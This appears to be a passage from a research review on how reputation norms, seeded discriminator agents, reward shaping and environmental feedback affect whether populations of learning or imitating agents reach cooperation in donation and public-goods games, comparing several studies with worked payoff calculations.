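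More recent work also suggests that learners struggle to learn the effects their actions have through reputation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent with two partners that always followed stern judging. Agents in this model can donate any amount up to a maximum. Three standard actor-critic methods earned 30–49% of the payoff from full cooperation, and they learned to donate the same amount whatever the partner's reputation. A method that calculates how each donation changes later reputations, and therefore later help, earned 72–93%. The partners' policies never changed, so erratic partners can't have caused the failure. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the long path from an action, through other agents' judgments, to a later reward.

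That evidence is limited because the standard methods had difficulty with more than learning to discriminate. The same methods earned only 33–49% when the partners followed simple standing, although helping everyone was then the best response.

### Agreeing on which label means good

The agents also have to converge on what the reputation labels mean. Researchers call the labels "good" and "bad", but a learner observes only a 1 or a 0 and starts with no rule that it should help a partner labeled 1.

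Stern judging can support full cooperation whether agents help good partners or bad ones. Discriminators help good partners and refuse bad ones, and mirror discriminators do the reverse. Under stern judging, helping a bad partner and refusing a good one both earn a bad label, so in a population of mirror discriminators everyone is bad and everyone helps. In the imitation model of Santos and colleagues, a population of 50 spends roughly half its time with everyone discriminating and half with everyone using the mirror strategy, and it cooperates in both cases. Stern judging was the only norm in their study that supported cooperation with either strategy.

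Cooperation falls when a population is divided between discriminators and mirror discriminators, even though either conditional strategy would produce full cooperation if every agent used it. Discriminators always have good reputations and mirror discriminators always have bad ones, so each group helps its own members and refuses to help the other's. If ten agents split evenly, each has four possible partners from its own group and five from the other, so the cooperation rate is 44%. With a split of eight to two, it is 64%.

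Imitation largely avoids this problem. Santos and colleagues assume that new strategies appear rarely, so the whole population usually adopts one strategy before another appears. An agent that copies a strategy also copies how it interprets the labels. Independent learners don't copy each other, so early in training some may begin to favour partners labelled 1 while others favour those labelled 0. If the two groups are equally large, a learner with a good label gains as much help from one group as it loses from the other, so it has no incentive to earn that label.

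### Adding fixed discriminators

As a first remedy, Anastassacos and colleagues seeded the population with agents that always discriminate and never learn. They used ten agents with b/c = 5, kept stern judging in place and trained for 50,000 episodes, five times as long as before. Without seeded agents, unconditional defection was still the usual outcome despite the longer training.

The population shifted suddenly to reliable cooperation when fixed discriminators made up 20% of it, or two agents out of ten. The same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes. The threshold is close to what a simple cost-benefit comparison predicts, since c/b is 0.2 in this game.

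The seeded agents make a good label valuable from the first episode, because some partners are certain to act on it, and this limits how much a defector can gain. They also settle which label means good. The learners mostly adopted the discriminator strategy themselves. The mirror strategy did not survive, and the learners did not become unconditional cooperators.

Seeding did not help under the norm that labels everyone bad, but this is a weak comparison. A discriminator that sees only bad labels refuses everyone, so the seeded agents in that condition behaved like defectors except when a labelling error occurred.

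The remedy drops the assumption that every agent pursues its own reward. Two of the ten agents keep helping good partners even when this lowers their own payoff, and somebody has to supply these agents and prevent them from adapting. Anastassacos and colleagues think this may be easy where the seeded agents are software bots, but impractical where agents have to be physically present or where nobody controls the population. The experiment shows that learners respond to a working reputation system that part of the population already maintains, but not that they would build one themselves.

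### Rewarding agents for doing well against themselves

The second remedy leaves every agent free to learn but changes what it learns from. After an encounter, the agent also receives credit for the payoff it would have earned against a copy of itself with the same label. Anastassacos and colleagues call this introspection. If U is the payoff from the real encounter, S the payoff from the imagined one and λ the weight on introspection, the agent's reward is

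R = (1 − λ)U + λS.

The imagined encounter does not affect the agent's reputation. A defector earns S = 0 because its copy also defects. An agent that helps partners with its own label earns S = b − c.

It is easy to see why this encourages cooperation. Suppose an agent compares helping partners who share its label with refusing them, and expects no real partner to treat it any better for helping. Helping adds λ(b − c) to its reward through the imagined encounter and costs at most (1 − λ)c in the real one. It is worthwhile if λ(b − c) > (1 − λ)c, which simplifies to

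λ > c/b.

With b/c = 5, any introspection weight λ above 0.2 gives the agent a reason to help even in a population of defectors, so defection is no longer the safe choice. Anastassacos and colleagues compare introspection to assortative matching in evolutionary theory, where similar types meet more often than they would by chance. An agent with weight λ learns as if it met a copy of itself in a fraction λ of its encounters.

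At b/c = 5, introspection raised cooperation to about 75% at best. The published account gives the best setting as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another. Its formula also uses this number as the weight on the real payoff, while its text treats it as the level of introspection. A setting of 0.6 could therefore mean λ = 0.4 or λ = 0.6, both well above 0.2.

Disagreement over what the labels meant kept cooperation from going higher. Agents used conditional strategies almost 90% of the time, but some were discriminators and others were mirror discriminators. Introspection doesn't favor either strategy, because an agent's copy has the same label and reads it the same way, and both strategies earn b − c against themselves.

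The drawback of this remedy is that agents no longer maximise their own payoff. When λ exceeds c/b, the altered reward can make helping attractive whether or not anyone acts on the agent's reputation, so cooperation is weak evidence that reputation provides the incentive. Changing rewards may also work less well in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested a related change, in which an agent also values its partner's reward. In a two-player stag hunt, one such agent was almost as effective as two. In a five-player version where everyone played with everyone else, even several such agents sometimes failed to bring about cooperation.

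The two remedies complement each other because introspection makes agents willing to help and seeded discriminators show them which label marks a partner to help. With 5% seeded agents and an introspection setting of 0.6, Anastassacos and colleagues obtained at least 90% cooperation at b/c = 5, which is about the most that the agents' random moves allow. A share of 5% implies a population of at least 20, larger than in the main experiment. When agents also had to learn the norm, the combination needed far more seeded agents.

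The combination reduces the number of seeded agents by changing the rewards of all the others. A designer who controls the whole population can both seed agents and change rewards. If the agents have different owners, someone has to supply the fixed discriminators, and every other owner has to let its agent pursue something other than its own payoff.

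## The view that a game which responds to behaviour favours cooperation

The third view is that a changing game can itself support cooperation, provided the payoffs respond to what the agents do. The first two positions disagree about learners in a fixed game. If cooperation improves the environment and defection degrades it, widespread defection destroys the conditions that made defecting attractive. The evidence comes mainly from models that combine environmental feedback with either reputation or learning, but not both. In the models with reputation, agents imitate each other instead of learning.

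### Defection that leads to a worse game

Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, studied pairs of players who meet repeatedly in a game with several payoff states, where their actions affect which state comes next. The main example has two states with the same c, but b is higher in the first. The players reach or stay in the first state only if both have just cooperated. Each player's choice depends on the current state and the previous round, and successful strategies spread by imitation. The model has no reputations. For some values of b, the population soon cooperates almost all the time, even though there would be little cooperation in either state alone.

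The reason is that a defector loses twice. Its partner may cooperate less, and both players move to a less valuable game. Suppose both use Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which cooperates if both did the same thing in the previous round, and one of them defects once. Writing b₁ and b₂ for the benefits in the better and worse states, the defector's next three rounds go as follows:

- It defects against a cooperating partner and earns b₁.
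- Both players defect, because their last actions differed, and earn 0.
- Both cooperate again, but in the worse state, and earn b₂ − c.

After that they are back in the better state. Three rounds of steady cooperation would have earned 3(b₁ − c), so if the players count later rounds fully, a single defection doesn't pay when

2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

In a game that never changes, b₁ and b₂ are equal, so the condition is b ≥ 2c. With c = 1, benefits of 1.8 and 1.2 are each too low on their own, but together they give 2 × 1.8 − 1.2 = 2.4, which is above the required 2.

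Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight deterministic rules in which the last round's actions alone decide the next state. Cooperation evolved only when mutual cooperation led to the better state and mutual defection to the worse one. The state that followed a defection by just one player made no difference. This fits the calculation above, since both players defect in the round after a single defection and earn nothing in either state. In a version with four players and five states, cooperation was highest when defection degraded the game immediately and lowest when the benefits were high in every state.

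These players still rely on remembering each other. Strangers can't do that, so the next step is to add reputations.

### A shared resource that changes who pays

Jiang and colleagues model a large population with random partners, public reputations and one shared resource. The payoff state is a number n between 0 (scarcity) and 1 (abundance). The benefit b stays the same throughout, but n decides which action is costly. Cooperating costs nc and defecting costs (1 − n)c. With b = 2 and c = 1, an agent's payoffs at the two extremes are:

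| | Abundance (n = 1) | Scarcity (n = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent cooperates, partner defects** | −1 | 0 |
| **Agent defects, partner cooperates** | 2 | 1 |
| **Both defect** | 0 | −1 |

In abundance this is the ordinary donation game. In scarcity, cooperating does not reduce a player's own payoff and defecting reduces it by 1, so cooperation is better whatever the partner does. Between the extremes, cooperating reduces the player's payoff by (2n − 1)c more than defecting does, and this difference is zero at n = 1/2. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a fishery, where overfishing seems to do little harm while fish are plentiful, but restraint becomes necessary for survival when stocks are close to collapse.

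The resource changes according to

dn/dt = η n(1 − n) [θf − (1 − f)],

where f is the share of actions that are cooperative. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1. Cooperation restores the resource with strength θ and defection depletes it with strength 1, so n rises when f is above 1/(1 + θ). With θ = 2, a third of actions must be cooperative. The rate η affects how fast the system settles but not, in general, where.

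Discriminators, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors compete under the replicator equation. Reputations adjust much faster than strategies, so each strategy's payoff reflects the reputations its players would have after many encounters.

### How feedback lowers the barrier to cooperation

Start with only discriminators and defectors, and hold n fixed. The two strategies act differently only toward good partners. The discriminator helps them, which costs (2n − 1)c more than refusing. With error rates of 2%, trying to help raises its chance of a good label by 0.94. The label brings it b whenever it meets another discriminator, and discriminators make up a share x of the population. They therefore earn more than defectors if

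0.94 b x > (2n − 1) c.

The left side is the value of a good label and the right side is its price. For b = 2 and c = 1, this gives:

| Payoff state n | Extra cost of helping | Share of discriminators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 or less | none | any |

In permanent abundance, discriminators who start below 53% die out. Environmental feedback changes this because the population doesn't stay in abundance. If 10% are discriminators at n = 1, their share falls at first. But most actions are then defections, so n falls, and so does the share discriminators need in order to spread. Once n is below 1/2, discriminators earn more than defectors however few they are. As they spread, cooperation rises and the resource recovers. By the time n is high again, there are enough of them to hold out against defectors. In most of the simulations, only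 discriminators remain at the end.

The result also holds with all three strategies present. With b = 3, θ = 3 and stern judging, Jiang and colleagues find that the population ends up with only discriminators from any starting mix that includes at least a few of them, since imitation can't introduce a strategy that nobody uses. With n fixed at 1, it could end with either discriminators or defectors, and with n fixed at 0, with either discriminators or unconditional cooperators. Simulations of individual agents agree with the equations. The simple standing and shunning norms also lead to all discriminators with the same b and θ.

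When only unconditional cooperators and defectors compete, reputation has no effect and the model cycles endlessly. Cooperators spread when the resource is scarce and restore it, then defectors take over and deplete it. Scarcity is therefore enough to start cooperation, but reputation sustains it once defecting has little downside again.

### Where the result fails

A population of discriminators doesn't necessarily cooperate much. Under stern judging or simple standing, the model's formulas imply that 96% of discriminators have good labels and 94% of actions are cooperative. Under shunning or image scoring, refusing a bad partner earns a bad label, so bad labels spread. Only 34% of discriminators have good labels, and 33% of actions are cooperative. With θ = 2, this is just short of the third needed to restore the resource, so it stays degraded even though the whole population consists of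 discriminators. With θ = 5, the resource recovers because it needs only 17% cooperation.

Shunning can also produce oscillations. With θ = 0.5, the resource recovers only if two thirds of actions are cooperative, which discriminators under shunning can't achieve. The resource declines until n is below 1/2, where unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators. The cooperators then spread and restore the resource, and discriminators regain the advantage. Defectors are not part of these cycles, but neither the resource nor the mix of strategies stabilizes.

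Image scoring is the clearest exception. Jiang and colleagues report that, even with feedback, populations can end in defection, some after fluctuating for a long time. Other starting points lead to a lasting mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators. It is hard to see from the equations why a population would stay at defection. When everyone defects, n falls toward 0, where a cooperator earns more than a defector, so even a few cooperators should be able to spread. The reported endpoint might therefore be a very long stay near defection, but even then feedback doesn't make cooperation reliable under this norm.

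The last exception arises when b is barely larger than c. With b = 1.01 and c = 1, discriminators can't resist defectors when the resource is abundant, even if they make up almost the whole population, because 0.94 × 1.01 is less than 1. Defectors return whenever the resource recovers, deplete it, and decline again when it is scarce. At these error rates, b/c must be above about 1.06 for discriminators to keep their gains.

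Feedback also affects which norm does best. In separate simulations, every agent is a discriminator, but two groups judge by different norms, and agents move toward the group with higher payoffs. At b = 2 and θ = 2, stern judging displaces both shunning and image scoring from any starting split. The outcome against simple standing depends on the initial group sizes, although stern judging wins from more of them than simple standing does. Image scoring beats shunning when n is fixed at a low value, because shunning excludes so many partners that agents miss profitable cooperation. That advantage largely disappears once the resource can change.

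### The assumption about scarcity

The escape from defection depends on the assumption that defecting yields a lower payoff than cooperating when resources run low. Below n = 1/2 the game is no longer a social dilemma, so even an agent that cares only about its current payoff, and not its reputation, should cooperate.

This is plausible where defecting means taking a risk that is safe only when resources are abundant. In other settings the opposite seems just as likely. A fisher with almost nothing to eat may lose more by holding back than one with a full net. Jiang and colleagues cite a field experiment in Siberia in which sharing depended strongly on past reputation when environmental risk was high. That supports the view that reputation matters in hard times, but it doesn't show that people who refuse to share are immediately worse off.

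Suppose that scarcity increases the temptation to defect, so that b stays at 2 but the extra cost of helping rises from 1 in abundance to 1.5 in scarcity. By the same formula, discriminators must make up 53% of the population in abundance and 80% in scarcity. A population with 60% discriminators would keep cooperating if the resource started out plentiful, but would slide into defection if the resource started out degraded. Universal defection is now stable at every level of the resource, and feedback reinforces it.

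Hilbe and colleagues report a similar limit for one-shot games without reputations. If cooperators are at a disadvantage in every state, they go extinct even with environmental feedback. Their repeated games avoid this problem because the two players who cause the damage also suffer it. In a large population with a shared resource, a single agent's action hardly changes n, and a defector bears only a small part of the damage it does.

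*Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that cooperation can spread without the assumption about scarcity if the damage from defection stays local. The study placed 1,600 agents on a network where each pair of neighbours has its own payoff state. Mutual cooperation leads to a richer donation game, and any defection leads to a poorer one. Cooperating costs 1 in both, so scarcity never penalises defection. With benefits of 6 in the richer game and 3 in the poorer one, cooperation still spread to the whole network after an initial dip.

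The gap between the two benefits mattered most. In the simulations, every population ended in full cooperation when the gap was above 1.6, whether the lower benefit was 1.1 or 10. When the benefits were 2.5 and 1.1, a gap of 1.4, full cooperation resulted in 938 of 1,000 runs and full defection in the other 62. On a regular grid, raising both benefits together had much less effect.

This is weak evidence about indirect reciprocity, because agents in this model don't use reputations to decide whom to help. An agent's reputation depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate, and it influences whom others imitate. Giving reputation more weight in imitation increased cooperation, but by less than widening the gap did. *An Evolutionary Game With the Game Transitions Based on the Markov Process* (Feng, Pi and colleagues, 2025) also uses reputation to guide imitation, but its games switch at random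 regardless of what the agents do, so there is no environmental feedback.

### Learners who protect a productive environment

All the agents discussed so far imitate. Geng and colleagues instead study agents that learn, and ask whether they will cooperate to protect the environment when they have no reputations. Their donation game has two states. The game moves to or stays in the productive state after mutual cooperation, and the degraded state after any defection. The benefit is b_A in the productive state and b_B in the degraded state. The same two agents play repeatedly, and each sees only the current state.

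Suppose both agents cooperate in both states. An agent that defects once saves c now. In the next encounter its partner still cooperates, but the state is degraded, so the agent receives b_B instead of b_A. If both then cooperate, the productive state returns. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if

γ (b_A − b_B) > c.

The comparison is the same when the current state is degraded, because defecting delays recovery by one round. With benefits of 5 and 2 and c = 1, γ must exceed one third. This threshold depends on the difference between the two benefits rather than their size, so with benefits of 10 and 9.5, no discount factor would be high enough.

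There are four ways to respond to two states. When exploration is rare, their stability is:

| Policy used by both agents | Condition for stability | With benefits 5 and 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both states | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | γ > 0.333 |
| Cooperate only in the productive state | γ > c/b_A | γ > 0.2 |
| Cooperate only in the degraded state | never stable | never stable |
| Defect in both states | always stable | always stable |

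The second policy needs less patience because it punishes defection more severely. After one defection, both agents defect until they happen to explore cooperation at the same time, much as under Grim Trigger. This also makes the policy fragile, because very patient agents would rather restore the productive state than keep defecting. At an exploration rate of 0.01, Geng and colleagues' exact condition implies that the policy is stable in this example only for γ below about 0.985.

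Unconditional cooperation, by contrast, tolerates exploration fairly well. An agent gains from protecting the state only if its partner cooperates both now and in the next encounter, each with probability 1 − ε/2. The required γ therefore rises only to 0.337 at ε = 0.01 and 0.37 at ε = 0.1. This policy is never stable in an ordinary repeated donation game, because an agent can exploit it without penalty, but here the fall in b serves as the penalty.

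In 100 simulation runs with the same learning settings as the team's reputation simulations, agents that initially preferred defection consistently learned to cooperate in both states. γ was 0.999, again far above the threshold, so the runs don't test the formula near that threshold. They also don't show that feedback removes the defecting outcome. Defection in both states remains stable because one agent can't restore the environment alone. In Jiang and colleagues' model, by contrast, scarcity rewards even a lone cooperator.

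Larger groups weaken the incentive. Geng and colleagues also study a public goods game, in which agents pay c into a pool that the game multiplies by a factor r and divides equally among k members. The factor is r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the share of defectors, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperating in both states is stable when

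k < r_A + γ (r_A − r_B).

The simulations used r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, which gives a group-size limit of about 4.4. At these values, groups of three or four can sustain cooperation but groups of five can't, because each additional member reduces the effect of one agent's choice on the shared state. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

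Both models let agents see the payoff state, but whether this helps cooperation depends on the game. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found that some two-state games support cooperation only if players know the state exactly, while in others cooperation is most common when they know nothing about it. The study concerns evolving strategies, so it doesn't establish which kind of information would help learning agents cooperate.

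### Combining learning, reputation and feedback

Geng and colleagues analyse reputation and environmental feedback separately, but their formulas suggest how the two incentives would compare. Suppose 100 learners share one payoff state, with c = 1 and a benefit of 5 that falls to 2 when the state is degraded. If the chance of degradation equals the share of defectors, one refusal raises that chance by 0.01. The refusing agent saves 1 and expects to lose 0.03 in each later encounter while the degraded state lasts. Protecting the environment is therefore a poor reason to cooperate unless the damage lasts for more than 33 encounters, or longer for learners that discount the future.

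Reputation provides a much stronger incentive in a population of this size. Under image scoring with q = 0.9, a bad label lowers the expected payoff in the next encounter by 4.5 if the state is productive, but by only 1.8 if it is degraded. If the state stays the same from one encounter to the next, helping is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 0.222 in the productive state and above 0.556 in the degraded one. Learners with γ between these values would have an incentive to help in the productive state but not in the degraded one. This feedback would make recovery harder, unlike the feedback in Jiang and colleagues' model. The calculation covers only incentives, and it keeps the restriction that agents must refuse bad partners.

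Work that combines all three elements is still at an early stage. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) outlines a doctoral project that aims to do so. Its results so far cover learning, reputation and changing partners, but with fixed payoffs. In a population of 500 Q-learners, each agent sees its own and its partner's reputation before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The population learned to discriminate and cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but collapsed into defection under image scoring and shunning.

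In these runs, discriminators and defectors competed at first, but once enough agents discriminated, the rest quickly followed. This tipping point took fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing. Success also depended on the learning algorithm, and variants with noisier updates did better. The runs didn't test whether a responsive environment would help.

Chiva Gil plans to extend the work to environments such as Coin Game and Cleanup. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if some of them spend time cleaning a river, so the payoffs depend on earlier behaviour. Cooperation in these environments is a sequence of movements rather than a single choice between two actions, and a norm would have to evaluate the whole sequence in context. Agents would also have to learn how to act in the environment and how their reputations affect their payoffs at the same time.

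## Whether learners get from defection to cooperation

On both the optimistic and the sceptical view, general defection and reputation-based cooperation can each be stable in a game with fixed payoffs. The views differ on which one learners reach. Three studies, by Anastassacos and colleagues, Smit and Santos, and Geng and colleagues, bear directly on this question. All three combine learning and reputation with changing partners but fixed payoffs.

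### Three experiments side by side

| | Anastassacos and colleagues | Smit and Santos | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population** | 10 | 50, in groups of 45 and 5 | 100 |
| **Game** | two-sided | one-sided | two-sided |
| **Norm** | stern judging | one norm within groups, one between groups | image scoring |
| **What an agent observes** | apparently only the partner's label | the partner's label and whether they share a group | its own label and, 90% of the time, the partner's |
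| **Permitted actions** | help or refuse anyone | help or refuse anyone | help or refuse a good partner, always refuse a bad one |
| **Weight on later rewards** | γ = 0.99 | no γ; help received counts toward the agent's last action as donor | γ = 0.999 |
| **Exploration rate** | fixed at 0.1 | fixed at 0.1 | falls from 1 to 0.01 |
| **Learning rate** | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Batch size** | not reported | 1 | 64 |
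| **Starting point** | not reported | varied in some runs | prefers defection everywhere |
| **Result** | defection at b/c = 5, 40% cooperation at b/c = 10 | at b/c = 10, 65% cooperation under stern judging and 9% under simple standing | discriminators at b/c = 5 |

Patience can't explain the disagreement, because discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 are both far above the threshold of about 0.22 at b/c = 5. The norm alone can't explain it either. Stern judging is the better norm in evolutionary theory, yet at b/c = 5 learners defected under stern judging and cooperated under image scoring.

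A more likely explanation is the rule that agents must refuse bad partners, combined with an exploration rate that starts at 1. Suppose every agent in the model of Geng and colleagues prefers to defect. Because of exploration, it still helps a partner it treats as good with probability ε/2, but it never helps a partner whose bad label it sees. A good label therefore raises the chance of receiving help by qε/2, and helping is the better choice if

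γqb × ε/2 > c.

With b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, this holds when ε is above about 0.44. At ε = 1, helping a good partner is worth about 1.25 more than refusing, even though everyone else prefers to defect. Defection is therefore not stable early in these runs. If exploration falls slowly enough, agents can learn to help while the incentive lasts, and by the time ε is low there are enough discriminators to sustain cooperation.

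This early incentive disappears when agents are free to help bad partners. A population that prefers to defect then helps good and bad partners equally often, so agents get no extra help for having a good label at any exploration rate. The learners in the 2021 experiment were in this situation.

Geng and colleagues say that sampling noise led agents away from defection, but in their image-scoring runs the exploration schedule alone may have done so. The schedule can't explain the change in their runs with the leading eight norms. Agents in those runs were apparently free to help anyone, and in that setting defection is stable at every exploration rate.

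The agents' observations could also matter, since only the agents in Geng and colleagues' study saw their own label. None of the three studies changes these settings one at a time, so we can't tell from them which difference is decisive. Chiva Gil's project comes closest by comparing learning algorithms, and it found that those with noisier updates did better. A useful next experiment would be to repeat the image-scoring runs with exploration fixed at 0.1 and agents free to help bad partners.

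### A population divided into two groups

Smit and Santos study fairness as well as cooperation. Their population has a majority group (90%) and a minority group (10%) that are otherwise identical. A donor sees the recipient's label and whether the two share a group, which gives four situations and 16 possible strategies. The social norm can also judge encounters within a group differently from encounters between groups, so there are 256 possible norms. They measure fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

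Before simulating any learners, the researchers tested the evolutionary stability of all 65,536 combinations of a norm and one strategy for each group, with b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1%. If the majority always defects, no stable combination has the minority cooperating, even among its own members. But a majority can keep cooperating while the minority defects.

A rough calculation shows why. On average, an agent is a recipient once before its label is replaced. A minority agent meets a minority partner in that encounter 10% of the time, so if only the minority rewards good labels, the agent's label is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1. If only the majority rewards good labels, a majority agent's label is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. By this estimate, a minority surrounded by defectors could sustain cooperation only if b/c were above 10.

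The majority's behaviour therefore matters much more than the minority's. The norm for encounters within groups also matters more than the norm between groups, since most encounters take place within the majority. With image scoring within groups, cooperation collapses completely. With stern judging or simple standing within groups, it stays above 96% even if shunning applies between groups. If image scoring applies between groups instead, the most cooperative stable outcome has 87.5% cooperation. In that outcome, the majority always helps its own members and discriminates by label among outsiders, while the minority helps nobody.

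However, group bias is not stable when one group takes group membership into account and the other ignores it altogether.

These are results about stability. To see what learners reach, Smit and Santos ran 50 simulations of 250,000 encounters for each norm, with b/c raised to 10. The table compares the most cooperative stable outcome with what the Q-learners did on average:

| Norm within groups | Norm between groups | Predicted cooperation | Learned cooperation | Learned fairness |
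|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 97.1% | 65% | 0.91 |
| Stern judging | Shunning | 96.5% | 72% | 0.73 |
| Shunning | Stern judging | 84.9% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 97.1% | 9% | 0.74 |
| Image scoring | Image scoring | 0% | 10% | 0.71 |

Random moves alone produce about 5% cooperation, so 9% or 10% is close to general defection. Simple standing and stern judging are predicted to produce the same level of cooperation, but only stern judging reliably moved learners toward it. Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need a strict norm. That conclusion may not hold for other kinds of learner, because Chiva Gil's agents, which also saw their own reputations, learned to cooperate under simple standing too.

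The article describes stern judging as little affected by the move to learning, which understates a fall in cooperation from 97% to 65%. Random moves explain only part of the gap, since discriminators who explore at a rate of 0.1 would still cooperate in nearly 90% of encounters. The averages also hide large differences between runs. With stern judging within groups and simple standing between them, the simulations ended in three patterns of behaviour, each about equally often.

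Agents' initial strategies mattered more when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was lower. Smit and Santos started some agents as discriminators that ignored group membership by setting their initial Q-values, and the population's chance of reaching cooperation depended strongly on the number of these agents. Unlike the fixed discriminators in the 2021 experiment, these agents could still learn to defect, so discriminators can help a population reach cooperation even if their strategy isn't fixed.

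These agents may have an advantage because of how they learn. When an agent receives help, it credits the same donor action that earned its current label, so it can learn that helping leads to a later reward without seeing its own label or using a discount factor. In the two-sided game of Anastassacos and colleagues, by contrast, the reward that follows an action comes from a partner responding to the label the agent had before acting.

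This kind of learning is also very noisy. Suppose b = 10 and everyone helps half the time, whatever the label. Refusing then has an average value of 2.5 and helping 2, because half of an agent's updates come from turns as a donor and half from turns as a recipient. With a learning rate of 0.1, receiving one donation after refusing raises the estimate for refusing from 2.5 to 3.25. That step is larger than the difference between the two actions' average values, so their ranking will often change by chance.

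### How noise moves learners between outcomes

Such chance reversals can move a population out of a stable outcome. An unusual run of encounters can shift a learner's estimates enough to change which action ranks first. The learner then acts differently and has different experiences, which may lead it toward another stable outcome.

Geng and colleagues calculate how often learners move from defection to cooperation in a stag hunt without reputations. Each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 2. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable. The researchers track the difference between a learner's estimated values for cooperating and defecting. The average update pulls this difference toward its long-run value, while sampling noise moves it up and down. The learner switches when the difference crosses zero.

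Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection. When exploration is rare, but each batch still contains many exploratory moves, the escape rates are dominated by these factors:

- **Leaving defection:** exp[−B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)]
- **Leaving cooperation:** exp[−B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²)]

With the payoffs above and a learning rate α of 0.1, the exponent is −B × 1/(0.1 × 16) = −0.625B for leaving defection and −B × 4/(0.1 × 1) = −40B for leaving cooperation. Learners therefore leave defection far sooner than they leave cooperation, so in the long run they spend most of their time cooperating.

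The numerators measure the current action's advantage, which is 1 at mutual defection and 2 at mutual cooperation. The denominators measure the noise, most of which comes from the action that agents rarely try. Defectors have few samples of cooperation, and its payoff is usually 0 but rises to 4 if the partner explores at the same time. One or two such coincidences in a batch can make cooperation look attractive. Cooperators have few samples of defection, but its payoff varies only between 1 and 2, so their estimates are less likely to mislead them.

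Batch size affects escape from defection much more than it affects the noise. By the square-root rule, doubling the batch from 16 to 32 reduces the noise by about 30%, but it divides the leading factor for leaving defection by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The formulas leave out slower-changing factors, so they are better for comparing batch sizes than for predicting how long an escape takes.

The simulations used an exploration rate of 0.1, which isn't negligible. At that rate, the full formula gives exponents of about −0.47B and −19.6B, so the asymmetry is smaller but still very large. Geng and colleagues started the learners in defection and found that they switched rapidly to cooperation with small batches but kept defecting with large ones.

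How far this applies to reputation is uncertain. In the calculation, each learner plays against a copy of its own current policy, so both sides switch to cooperation together. In a population of independent learners, an agent that switches by chance usually meets partners who still defect, and it has to learn how to treat both good and bad partners. Noise also can't create an incentive to cooperate. It can move learners into a cooperative outcome that reputation has made stable, but the plain donation game has no stable cooperative outcome.

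The formulas do suggest a way to compare the noise in the three reputation studies. Both exponents are proportional to B/α, so a learning rate ten times smaller has the same effect as a batch ten times larger. B/α was 10 for Smit and Santos and 640 for Geng and colleagues. For Anastassacos and colleagues, it was 100 if the agents updated from one stored encounter at a time, as the published update rule suggests, or about 4,000 if they averaged over the roughly 40 encounters that each agent had per episode.

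The learners that mostly defected may therefore have been either noisier than those of Geng and colleagues or much less noisy. A lack of noise could explain their failure to cooperate only if they were less noisy, and in that case a higher learning rate might have been enough to change the result.

### When an action pays only through other agents' judgments

Even when a good reputation is valuable, a learner has to discover that its own actions produce it. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem. A donation lowers the donor's reward immediately, but raises it only after the recipient has rated the donor and a later partner has responded to the changed reputation. The donation can also affect other agents' reputations, because a partner's rating may depend on whom it helped, so a single action can influence later rewards along many paths.

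Standard reinforcement learning estimates the combined effect from samples of actions and later rewards. It doesn't use the fact that each path consists of identifiable steps. Lin and colleagues calculate the effect of each step instead. On the shortest path, the later reward from donating slightly more is

b × (extra help per unit of reputation) × (reputation per unit of rating) × (rating per unit donated).

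Suppose b = 10 and the three effects are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Donating one more unit brings 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.6 units of later reward, well above the 1 unit given up. The full method adds up the effects along every path. Software for training neural networks can do this automatically.

The agent can't see how its partners make decisions, so it has to build its own models of them. Training repeats three steps:

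1. The agent plays with its real partners and records their public actions and ratings.
2. It fits a small neural network to each partner's behaviour, then holds these networks fixed.
3. It replays the same sequence of pairings with the networks in place of the partners, calculates how changes in its policy would affect its total reward, and adjusts the policy accordingly.

In the tests against stern judging, the agent first played 100 episodes with random donations. Without that stage, it saw too narrow a range of behaviour to model its partners well.

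The main experiment was harder than the tests against stern judging and simple standing, because the agent had to learn both how much to donate and how to rate others. One of its two partners always defected. The other gave more when its own reputation and the agent's were both high, so the agent benefited from improving both reputations. The new method earned 99% of the full-cooperation reference. The standard methods all learned constant policies, as they did in every test where the best response depended on reputation. One of them, TD3, learned in the main experiment to donate almost nothing to anyone, which avoids the immediate cost but gives up the later rewards.

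The 99% result partly reflects direct reciprocity, since the same partners met repeatedly within an episode. When each agent could donate to each partner only once per episode, performance fell to 79%. The agent still adjusted its donations according to reputation, but it rated everyone the same. That version is closer to indirect reciprocity, so 79% is the more relevant figure here.

These experiments test reputation with fixed payoffs and only one learning agent, while the others keep fixed policies. They show that a learner can join an established reputation system, but they don't test whether a population of learners can build one. The method worked in populations of up to 30, but those also had a single learner.

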